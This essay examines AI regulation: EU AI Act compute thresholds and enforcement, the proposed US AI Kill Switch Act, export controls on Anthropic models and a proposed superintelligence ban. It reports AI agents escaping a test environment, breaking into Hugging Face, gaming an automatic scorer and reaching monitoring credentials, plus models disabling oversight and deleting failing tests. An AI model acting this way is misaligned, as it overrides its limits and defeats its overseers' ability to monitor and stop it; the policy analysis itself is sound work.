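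Nobody can measure the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, so under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The cluster of 10,000 chips in the first section's example would cross the EU threshold in less than 12 days. The developer must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Act expects such early notice because developers plan their training and reserve the computing power well in advance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

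A developer can then try to rebut the presumption. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer must show, based on the model's capabilities, that the model presents no systemic risk. Rebuttal should become easier as a model ages, because the definition compares each model with the most advanced ones. A model that was among the best in 2023 might be far behind by 2026, even though its operation count hasn't changed.

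The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria it must consider, including the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the quality or size of the training data, the computing power used, the model's autonomy, and how many businesses use it. This power partly addresses Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 would have ignored small but dangerous models. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so a specialised model that only designed viruses would fall outside this chapter.

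### What developers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses a systemic risk, the provider must also:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
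- protect the model against theft and tampering.

A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The largest fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

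The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. Meta has not, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

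### Looking for risks that nobody has named

The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

The Code defines "loss of control" as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its list of possible causes includes a model improving itself and a model creating other AI systems on its own. A developer therefore has to consider Good's intelligence explosion, though writing the Code did not require predicting whether or when one would happen.

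Signatories must also look for systemic risks other than the four. They consider broad types of harm, such as harm to public health or to society as a whole, and how the model's abilities, tendencies and likely uses could lead to each. For every risk they identify, they write scenarios showing how it might happen, then test the model and decide whether the risk is acceptable under criteria they set beforehand. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour.

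This is a good answer to the claim that each scenario needs a different law. Legislators write one duty, and developers write the scenarios and revise them for each new model. In the invented example of 50 scenarios, suppose the four named risks cover 30 and the wider search finds 10 of the other 20. If developers reduce the losses by 10% in every scenario they work on, they save $30 billion by addressing the named risks and another $10 billion through the search. The search is worthwhile if it costs less than $10 billion, and legislators don't need to know which ten scenarios it will find.

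But developers have little reason to search hard for further risks. A company that identifies a fifth systemic risk has to spend money assessing and reducing it, which delays the model's release. Regulators can easily check whether a company tested its model's knowledge of pathogens, but they would find it much harder to prove that the company should have thought of a danger that nobody else had. The search is most likely to help if outside researchers take part, since they don't have to pay to reduce the risks they find.

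### How well computing power predicts danger

The Code removes the need to predict each scenario, but the threshold still depends on legislators' prediction that the most dangerous models would be among those that took the most computing power to train.

Experts disagree about how far regulators should rely on compute thresholds. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best initial filter available, because it tends to rise with capability and developers know it in advance. They don't think it should determine by itself which precautions a developer takes. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker calls current thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changing quickly.

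Better training methods are one cause of that change. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The table applies those rates to the three years after negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023.

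| Time for the requirement to halve | Operations needed in December 2026 to match a 10²⁵ model of December 2023 |
|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10²² |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer could match the older model with about a sixth of the operations and stay well below the threshold. This calculation assumes that the trend continued after 2023. The estimates are also based mainly on how well models predict text, so they may not apply equally to abilities such as planning a cyberattack.

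Developers and users can also improve a model after its main training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways to do this in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*. Examples include giving a model a web browser and having it check several answers before choosing one. Most of the methods improved performance on the relevant tasks more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and they typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore match one at the legal threshold on some tasks. The Act's count includes fine-tuning before release, but not the tools people add later or the computing power a model uses to reason for longer before it answers.

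The threshold also covers a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained at this scale. By June 2025 there were more than 30, according to Epoch AI's *Over 30 AI Models Have Been Trained at the Scale of GPT-4*. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Each developer can try to rebut the presumption, but if many do, the regulator will have less time for the few models that might be dangerous.

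Despite these faults, a threshold based on a count of operations works well for deciding which developers must notify the government early, though badly for deciding which models are safe. Testing what a model can do gives better evidence of danger, but nobody can run such a test before training, and a trained model may already be able to break out of it. The Act allows for the threshold's weakness by letting developers rebut the classification and letting the Commission designate smaller models, so the Act's success depends on whether the Commission uses that power.

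### Should the threshold rise or fall?

The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls 10²⁵ an initial figure, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. It doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall, and there are good arguments for both.

Some dangers depend on a fixed level of ability. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is dangerous however many better models exist. As that ability takes less computing power to produce, the threshold should fall. Other dangers come from new abilities, which are most likely to appear in the largest models. A government would concentrate on those models by raising the threshold as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so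 far would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year.

A single computing threshold can't identify both the largest models and smaller ones that have a specific dangerous ability. The Commission could raise the general threshold and designate smaller models when tests reveal such an ability. That would cost less than examining every model above a very low threshold, but officials would have to test models whose developers had never notified them.

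### Who can update the law

The Commission changes the threshold by adopting a delegated act, a legal measure on matters the original law left to the Commission. Parliament and the national governments then have three months to object, which either can extend to six. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stricter check. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would make the Department of Energy test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for dangers such as loss of control and use as a weapon. A developer that released such a model without taking part would have to pay at least $1 million a day. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the models covered, but Congress would have to approve it before it took effect.

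| Law or bill | Who can act on the threshold | Result if legislators do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can raise or lower it | The change takes effect |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | The Secretary of Energy can propose a new definition | The old definition remains |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | An under secretary of commerce can raise it | The change takes effect |
| SB 53 (California) | The Department of Technology can recommend changes | The old definition remains |

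Hawley and Blumenthal's approach has a democratic advantage, because whoever changes the definition decides which companies face very large penalties, and voters can remove members of Congress but not energy department officials. But Congress often fails to act for reasons unrelated to a proposal's merits. If the right threshold halves every eight months and each change takes two years, the legal threshold will be eight times too high by the time Congress corrects it. If each change takes one year, it will be less than three times too high.

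A possible compromise is to let an agency lower the threshold immediately, but the change would expire after a year or two unless legislators approved it. This would protect the public while legislators debate, and they would still make the final decision.

A quick procedure may go unused. As of 27 July 2026, the Act still had its original figure of 10²⁵, although Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it a year earlier. The Commission may have decided that no change was needed, or it may have been busy preparing to enforce the existing rules.

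### Defining the danger first

Schuett (2023) argues in *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* that legislators should not base a law's scope on the term "artificial intelligence", because common definitions are too vague and cover too much. They should first decide which risk they want to reduce, then describe the systems that cause it by technical approach, use or capabilities. For instance, a law to reduce wrongful arrests could cover police facial recognition, whether or not anybody considers the software intelligent.

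The 2021 proposal defined its scope mainly by use, and the later chapter added capabilities. Under Schuett's approach, each can be right for different risks. Unfair hiring decisions come mainly from an employer's choice to rely on software, so a rule about uses makes sense for them. A model that escapes its developer's control may have no user, so a rule about capabilities is the better choice. Schuett's method works less well for risks nobody has identified, because legislators can't describe the systems that cause them.

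For those risks, legislators can require a result and leave the method open. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues compare high-level principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to follow a particular testing protocol. A company knows how to comply with a specific rule, and a regulator can easily see whether it has. But specific rules go out of date quickly and encourage companies to satisfy the wording of a rule rather than its purpose. The paper recommends starting with principles while the risks are poorly understood, closely supervising how companies apply them, and adding specific rules as knowledge grows.

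The delays to the AI Act support this advice. The rules for high-risk uses had to wait for detailed standards, while the rules for general-purpose models took effect on time with broad duties and a voluntary Code. The next stage would be formal standards for general-purpose models. Developers that followed them would be presumed to comply with the Act, a certainty the Code doesn't provide. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for such standards, according to European Parliament Research.

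The approach also depends on a capable regulator. If officials lack the staff to question a company's interpretation of "safe", the company effectively decides what the law means, so Schuett and colleagues want governments to build expertise urgently. According to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, the AI Office had around 125 employees in autumn 2026. They are responsible for every general-purpose model on the European market.

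### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also interview a company's staff. Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was gaining 38 people for the work. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, a panel of 60 independent scientists supports it.

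The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to the 29th. The office sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. It separately asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

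The reporting duty had already produced mixed results. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July break-in at Hugging Face, but it filed no formal report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv in September. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company must report it. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026) argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

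In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. There was still no public sign of a fine or a recall.

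### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The investigation may depend on whether the Act applies before a company releases a model. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The Commission maintains that a developer's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Commission can act against any provider, starting in the testing phase, if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

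Four members of the European Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act. They say current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model gives this view some support, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

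The Commission's reading is most convincing for a model that the developer later sells, because a duty to assess risks would achieve little if it began only after customers had the model. The reading is least convincing for a model that a company keeps for its own use, perhaps to design its next model. California's SB 53 expressly covers internal use, so it is clearer than European law on this point.

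The EU could settle the matter by amending the Act so that all the duties for systemic risk begin when a training run is expected to cross the threshold, whether or not the developer ever sells the model. Legislators wouldn't need to predict what such a model might do, but they would still have to decide which companies the duties could apply to, because the EU may find it hard to fine a company that trains its models in Texas and sells nothing in Europe.

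Even for models on the market, some of the Commission's powers may be weaker than they appear. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company facing a recall could say it had shut the model down and was using a different one. He suggested that regulators could instead restrict a developer's models from using the internet until the developer had fixed its safety problems. According to an open letter described by Uuk, the strictest duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, including how much computing power they used. The letter calls on the EU to develop ways of checking these declarations.

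Enforcement also depends on politics. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. An unnamed EU official told AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe relies on their technology. The EU also had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export control orders, and the official admitted that this could happen again.

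## Emergency shutdown powers: the AI Kill Switch Act of 2026

European regulators can restrict the sale of a dangerous model, but an investigation takes months, and an AI system that escaped its developer's control could do damage in days. On 23 July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the federal government order a company to slow, restrict or shut down such a system. They cited the break-in at Hugging Face, for which OpenAI had publicly accepted responsibility two days earlier.

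### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on the market, and a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. To measure the models' full ability, the company had weakened the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

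Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The prototype was mainly responsible. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models and datasets it hosts, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

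OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, alongside a separate analysis by METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes both. METR and Redwood found that the roughly 700 attackers belonged to a group of about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. OpenAI had at first thought the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems properly, and attacked mainly to learn how to make the automatic scorer accept those answers.

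The agents behaved worst when they had a long time to work on a problem that might have been impossible. Training may have contributed, because OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents that completed a task by exploiting a flaw in their environment.

The dates, from Axios and Forlini, matter for judging whether a shutdown power would have helped.

| Date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
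| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board, and they decide not to stop the test |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, and a monitoring tool raises an alarm |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face |

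### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill if it offers such a system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

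A threshold set in dollars allows more computing as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second. Then $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If the price halved, a developer could use twice as many operations, 3.6 × 10²⁶, before the law applied. Better training methods would weaken the threshold further, as they do the European one.

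The revenue test could also exempt new models. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "technology" in the bill means a single model, every new model would escape the law until the January after its release, including the first months, when people know least about it. If the word means all of a company's AI systems, a developer the size of OpenAI would qualify at once. The bill doesn't specify which meaning applies.

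The bill provides a way to correct such mistakes. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

### What officials could order

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from answering requests, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of one. Any of these events would count:

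- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

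Once the Secretary has determined that a covered incident has occurred and consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, he or she may order the company to respond in proportion to the incident's nature and urgency. The company might slow the system down, disable one of its abilities, suspend it, shut it down completely, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. The company would carry out the order itself and officials would check that it had complied. The government would have no switch of its own for turning off AI, as Anadolu Agency points out.

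To see why smaller steps are worth having, suppose a malfunctioning model used by banks and hospitals creates an expected loss of $10 billion (an invented figure).

| Order | Expected loss prevented | Cost of disruption | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the model down for a day | $5 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| Disable only its ability to run code | $4 billion | $0.2 billion | $3.8 billion |

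If the Secretary could only choose between shutdown and inaction, shutting the model down would be right, but it would do $1.8 billion of extra damage to prevent $1 billion of loss. The bill requires CISA to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the general rules. Requiring the Secretary to do the same before each emergency order would be safer.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but the request would not suspend the order. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Unlike suspensions under the FRONTIER Act, these orders would have no set expiry date.

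Companies could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the larger fine is nearly 15 times what it earns in a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to pay the fine and keep a profitable model running, at least until the Attorney General persuaded a court to stop it.

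One clause could undermine the main duty because it doesn't count a technical defect as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company might discover in an emergency that its shutdown mechanism didn't work, repair it three weeks later and pay no penalty. CISA could reduce this risk by mandating regular drills, but the bill doesn't require it to.

### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

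The sponsors claimed in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the breach. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gave two reasons to doubt this. The bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a test of hacking ability. The breach also involved a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers only systems that a company offers to outsiders.

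The bill's text strongly supports the first point. The exclusion for testing applies to every kind of covered incident, and the definition of losing control repeats it. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* also concluded that an identical breach would not appear to trigger the emergency power. An official could still argue that anything the agents did outside the test environment was not part of the test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", and the agents were still trying to pass OpenAI's test when they attacked, so a court would probably side with the company.

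The second point is less certain. The definition of a covered company includes offering a system to outsiders, but the definition of a covered technology does not. Since OpenAI sells other models, an internal prototype might count if it cost enough to develop. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does offer to customers, was also involved in the breach.

CISA could use its yearly update to clarify which companies and systems the law covers, but it couldn't remove the exclusion for testing, because the bill gives it no power to change the definition of an incident. The bill's posted text doesn't support the claim in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that CISA would decide which incidents the bill covers.

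The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, so a rushed response to the scandal does not explain the mismatch. The sponsors had been preparing for a product that goes wrong while customers are using it, but the accident happened in a laboratory test. They then used the accident to promote the bill without removing the exclusion that probably puts it outside the bill's reach. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios, so the exclusion covers the setting in which all three companies had break-ins.

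Some exclusion makes sense because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and companies would have a reason to test less if every time they succeeded counted as an incident. Congress could limit the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment. A narrower amendment limited to cyberattacks that begin in tests would cover July's events, but not a model that escapes a test and copies itself onto rented computers without attacking anyone.

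### Triggers instead of forecasts

The bill depends on triggers, so its sponsors didn't have to predict when strong AI will arrive. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained the general idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer or government names a dangerous ability in advance and commits to certain protections if a model turns out to have it. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer must make the model very hard to steal or misuse before going further.

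Such a commitment can appeal to people who disagree about the future. Somebody who thinks the ability is 30 years away expects almost no burden until then, and somebody who expects it next spring gets protection next spring. They don't have to guess which company will get there first or through what research, but they do have to predict which sign will come before the harm, what response will work, and whether there will be time to carry it out.

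Karnofsky's triggers are mainly test results, which can appear before anyone is harmed. One of the bill's triggers requires 10 deaths. The others can be met earlier, but the Secretary may still issue an order only after an incident "has occurred", so a credible warning that a model is about to escape would not be enough.

People can also dispute whether a trigger has occurred. Adam Thierer described the system behind the Hugging Face breach as one that "was directed to do something, and then did it". METR and Redwood described agents trying to trick the scorer, which nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do. Under the bill, a company's lawyers could take Thierer's view and argue that its agents had pursued no unintended goal. People would also argue about the $100 million threshold, since one expert might count a customer's lost sales and another only the cost of repairs.

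Read literally, the same definition also covers trivial events. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test so that its program seems to work has pursued a goal its developer did not intend. The bill requires no minimum harm for this kind of incident, so companies might report thousands of them, and an official could overlook a serious one. Something similar happened within OpenAI on 27 June, when staff traced an alert to the message board and let the test continue.

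Even a clear trigger is useless if it comes too late. Suppose people take a time d to notice a trigger and a time r to respond, and the harm becomes irreversible after a time h. The response works only if

d + r < h.

The main attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July and had peaked by 13 July, so h was about five days. OpenAI didn't find out that its agents were responsible until 20 July, so d was 12 days. Even an immediate response to that discovery would have come a week after the peak. Between 16 and 20 July, the Secretary could have known about the attack but not which company to send an order to. If OpenAI had then taken all 15 days the bill allows for reporting, it would have reported on 4 August.

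Companies can shorten r by having software automatically pause an agent that seems to break the rules, then asking a person whether to resume it. But if a company runs 100,000 harmless agents a day and the software wrongly pauses one in 1,000, it interrupts 100 a day, and staff may start approving restarts without checking. The system must also be unable to access the shutdown mechanism. Axios reported that on 19 July OpenAI's agents could read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

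### Thierer's objections and the sponsors' reply

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Thierer argues against the bill, saying it is very unlikely that the government could use such a law immediately to stop a cyberattack. The dates of the Hugging Face attack support him. OpenAI could already stop its own agents, and it deactivated the prototype after the breach, but it had not known that the agents were attacking anyone. The bill does not explicitly require anyone to watch for trouble.

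Bill Gates told NBC News that AI systems are not yet at the point where they seize computers and can't be shut down, and that he would prefer mandatory monitoring (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). OpenAI's agents did take control of other people's computers, though nobody has reported that they resisted being switched off. Supporters of the bill answer that, in controlled tests, models have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to other servers. If later models succeed, monitoring would alert a company that it had lost control but wouldn't help it regain control. A good law would therefore require both monitoring and a working shutdown mechanism.

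Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do what the government requires and stop competing to be safer. This is a real risk if a rule specifies one shutdown mechanism, but a weaker argument against ensuring that some mechanism exists. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that no law guarantees that the leading developers can shut their systems down.

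His third worry is that the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, whose systems American law doesn't govern. He believes strict safety rules did the same to American commercial drone makers. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will trust AI with more important work if somebody can stop it. Beall may be right about many customers, but if he were right about all of them, developers would need no law. A company that runs a model on its own computers can usually cut off access already, so keeping that ability should be a small burden. The burden would be much greater for a company that publishes its weights, since it can't recall the copies other people have downloaded. A strict rule might stop it from publishing them.

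Finally, Thierer fears abuse. A government that can switch off an information system can use the threat to influence what the system tells people, which raises First Amendment concerns about free speech. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly for this reason and partly because it could have created a single point of failure. The AI bill is more limited, since each company would keep control of its own system and a court could review an order. But a company that depends on the government's goodwill might give in without going to court. Making orders expire automatically would help, because officials would have to justify them again in public.

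The sponsors' main reply is that AI has begun to act as well as answer questions, such as by making financial transactions or controlling transport, and that the government needs "clear authority and process" to stop it. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, by Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026), finds kill switch proposals dangerously unclear about who decides, what they shut off and when. Lieu and Moran name the person who decides, but they are much less clear about when to shut AI off, for the reasons above.

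### The export controls on Anthropic's models

The government had already restricted access to two AI models without a new law. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards that kept Fable, the public version, from using its full hacking abilities. Anthropic called the methods simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

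The controls barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, telling customers it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", Roll Call reported. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Commerce later let selected organisations use Mythos, then lifted the controls on 30 June but reserved the right to restore them. Also in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default.

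Opponents of the bill can fairly argue that the government can act without it. In the Fable case, the government acted before any known attack, got results, and obtained promises from Anthropic to work with officials on security and report malicious activity. The bill's emergency power would have been less useful because there was apparently no covered incident. People had found a way to misuse Fable, but the model had not pursued a goal of its own, hidden anything or caused mass casualties. The sponsors cite both this case and the Hugging Face breach, but the emergency power would probably have applied to neither.

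Export controls are still a poor substitute for a shutdown law. They took both models offline only because Anthropic couldn't tell who its users were. A company that verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, and controls on foreign access wouldn't stop a rogue model running inside a laboratory whose staff were all American.

| | Export controls of June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act |
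|---|---|---|
| Reason for acting | A way round a model's safeguards | A covered incident that has already occurred |
| Direct effect | Foreign nationals lose access | Anything from a slowdown to a complete shutdown |
| Rogue model with no foreign users | Probably no effect | Officials could order a shutdown |
| Dangerous model that people might misuse | Officials can restrict foreign access | Probably no emergency power |

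The June episode is therefore evidence that officials can already act, but that they should have a better way to do so. It also suggests that Congress should add a trigger for serious weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Otherwise officials would have to rely on export law again the next time researchers found such a weakness.

### What Congress might do next

Congress has not yet agreed to any version of a kill switch. In September the Senate blocked Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to install a shutdown mechanism. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, is closer to what Gates wants. According to Giella, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for identifying AI agents, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access.

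Lieu argued in August that Congress should act this year because of the continuing break-ins (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). By late November his bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. He will join the Democratic leadership in January, after his party's midterm victory. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees some signs that kill switches could win the large majorities needed to override a veto. If the bill lapses on 3 January, the sponsors could rewrite the exclusion for testing before reintroducing it.

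## Prohibition: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and make building it a crime, whereas an emergency shutdown law applies only once a dangerous system exists. The Act would also halt work on the most capable AI models until a new federal department had written safety rules. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day.

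Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported on a similar bill in Britain.

### What the bill would forbid

The bill would outlaw any system that meets either of two definitions of artificial superintelligence, according to the sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The first definition covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The second covers AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, nobody could develop, deploy, acquire or distribute such a system.

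The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar also wants to stop AI from developing new AI in place of people.

The pause would cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in the European AI Act. The new department's secretary would adjust this threshold every year. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems during the pause, or deploy any they had not yet released. The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules.

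After that, developers would have to submit a plan before starting work on an advanced model and get approval before releasing it. The new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of scientists, would monitor models throughout their development and use. It could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

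People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property, or face a "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as a legal action that dissolves the company and cancels its charter.

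Finally, the bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence worldwide through international agreements, cooperation with allies and measures such as export controls.

### Forbidding the source of the danger

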